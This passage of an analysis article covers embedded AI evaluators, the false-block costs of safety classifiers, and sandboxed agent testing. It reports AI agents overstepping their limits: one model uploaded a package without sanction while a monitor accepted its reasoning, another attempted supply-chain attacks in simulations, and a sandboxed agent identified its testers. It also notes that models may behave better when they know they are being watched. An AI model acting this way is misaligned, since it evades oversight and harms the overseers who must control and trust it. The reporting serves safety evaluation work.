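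The first agreements are narrower than these recommendations. On 16 November, OpenAI signed contracts with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

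Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. It can publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects readers from employees' mistaken recollections, but it could also keep a warning that only an employee could give out of the reports.

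Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Even if it would be, monitors could still allow unsanctioned actions by an agent that isn't attempting subversion. Mythos 5 wasn't secretly working against Anthropic when it uploaded the package, and the monitor read its reasoning but accepted its mistaken conclusion. Assessors should also test whether monitors catch a reckless agent that sincerely argues for the wrong answer.

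Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but an assessor with less business at stake would be more convincing.

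METR has better access in its separate investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, and METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The two organisations can extend the initial eight-week agreement. METR could provide an outside check on some of Anthropic's conclusions about its own models.

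### What the extra protection costs

Every additional blocking layer can also stop harmless work. Suppose two classifiers each block 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would block about 0.8%. In a run with 500 harmless actions, the agent would face about four unnecessary blocks instead of two. If every block ended the run, the share of runs that finished would fall from 13% to about 2%.

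Two classifiers that make the same mistakes add little protection over one. They also raise fewer extra false alarms than two classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, because they often block the same harmless actions. A company could therefore add a second classifier, see almost no extra disruption, and wrongly conclude that it had become much safer.

Safeguards that don't assess individual actions have other drawbacks. A closed network makes a test less like a real attack and may hide some of what a model can do. The loss of realism can also affect how a model behaves. An agent that knows who is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a well-contained test could make a model look safer than it is. In April, AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, and despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity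 of a person operating it.

The new precautions have also slowed the developers. In August, OpenAI slowed its testing and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It paused work on Astra until it could move the work to more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to take staff away from other work, and they note the risk that evaluators will see trade secrets.

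Delays can also harm safety if they hold up research on defences or tests of a model that others are about to use. But AISI's pause did not stop all its work. On 28 September, shortly before it resumed most of its evaluations, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra often attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations. Simulations can produce useful evidence about how an agent behaves without exposing outsiders to that behaviour.

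Testers have good reason to start with the safeguards that don't interrupt a run. Before the agent starts, they can close the network, check that the task has a permitted solution, write down the task's limits and give each run its own credentials. Monitors and reviewers will then have fewer dangerous routes to watch, and testers can save the closest supervision for the few exercises that need a connection.
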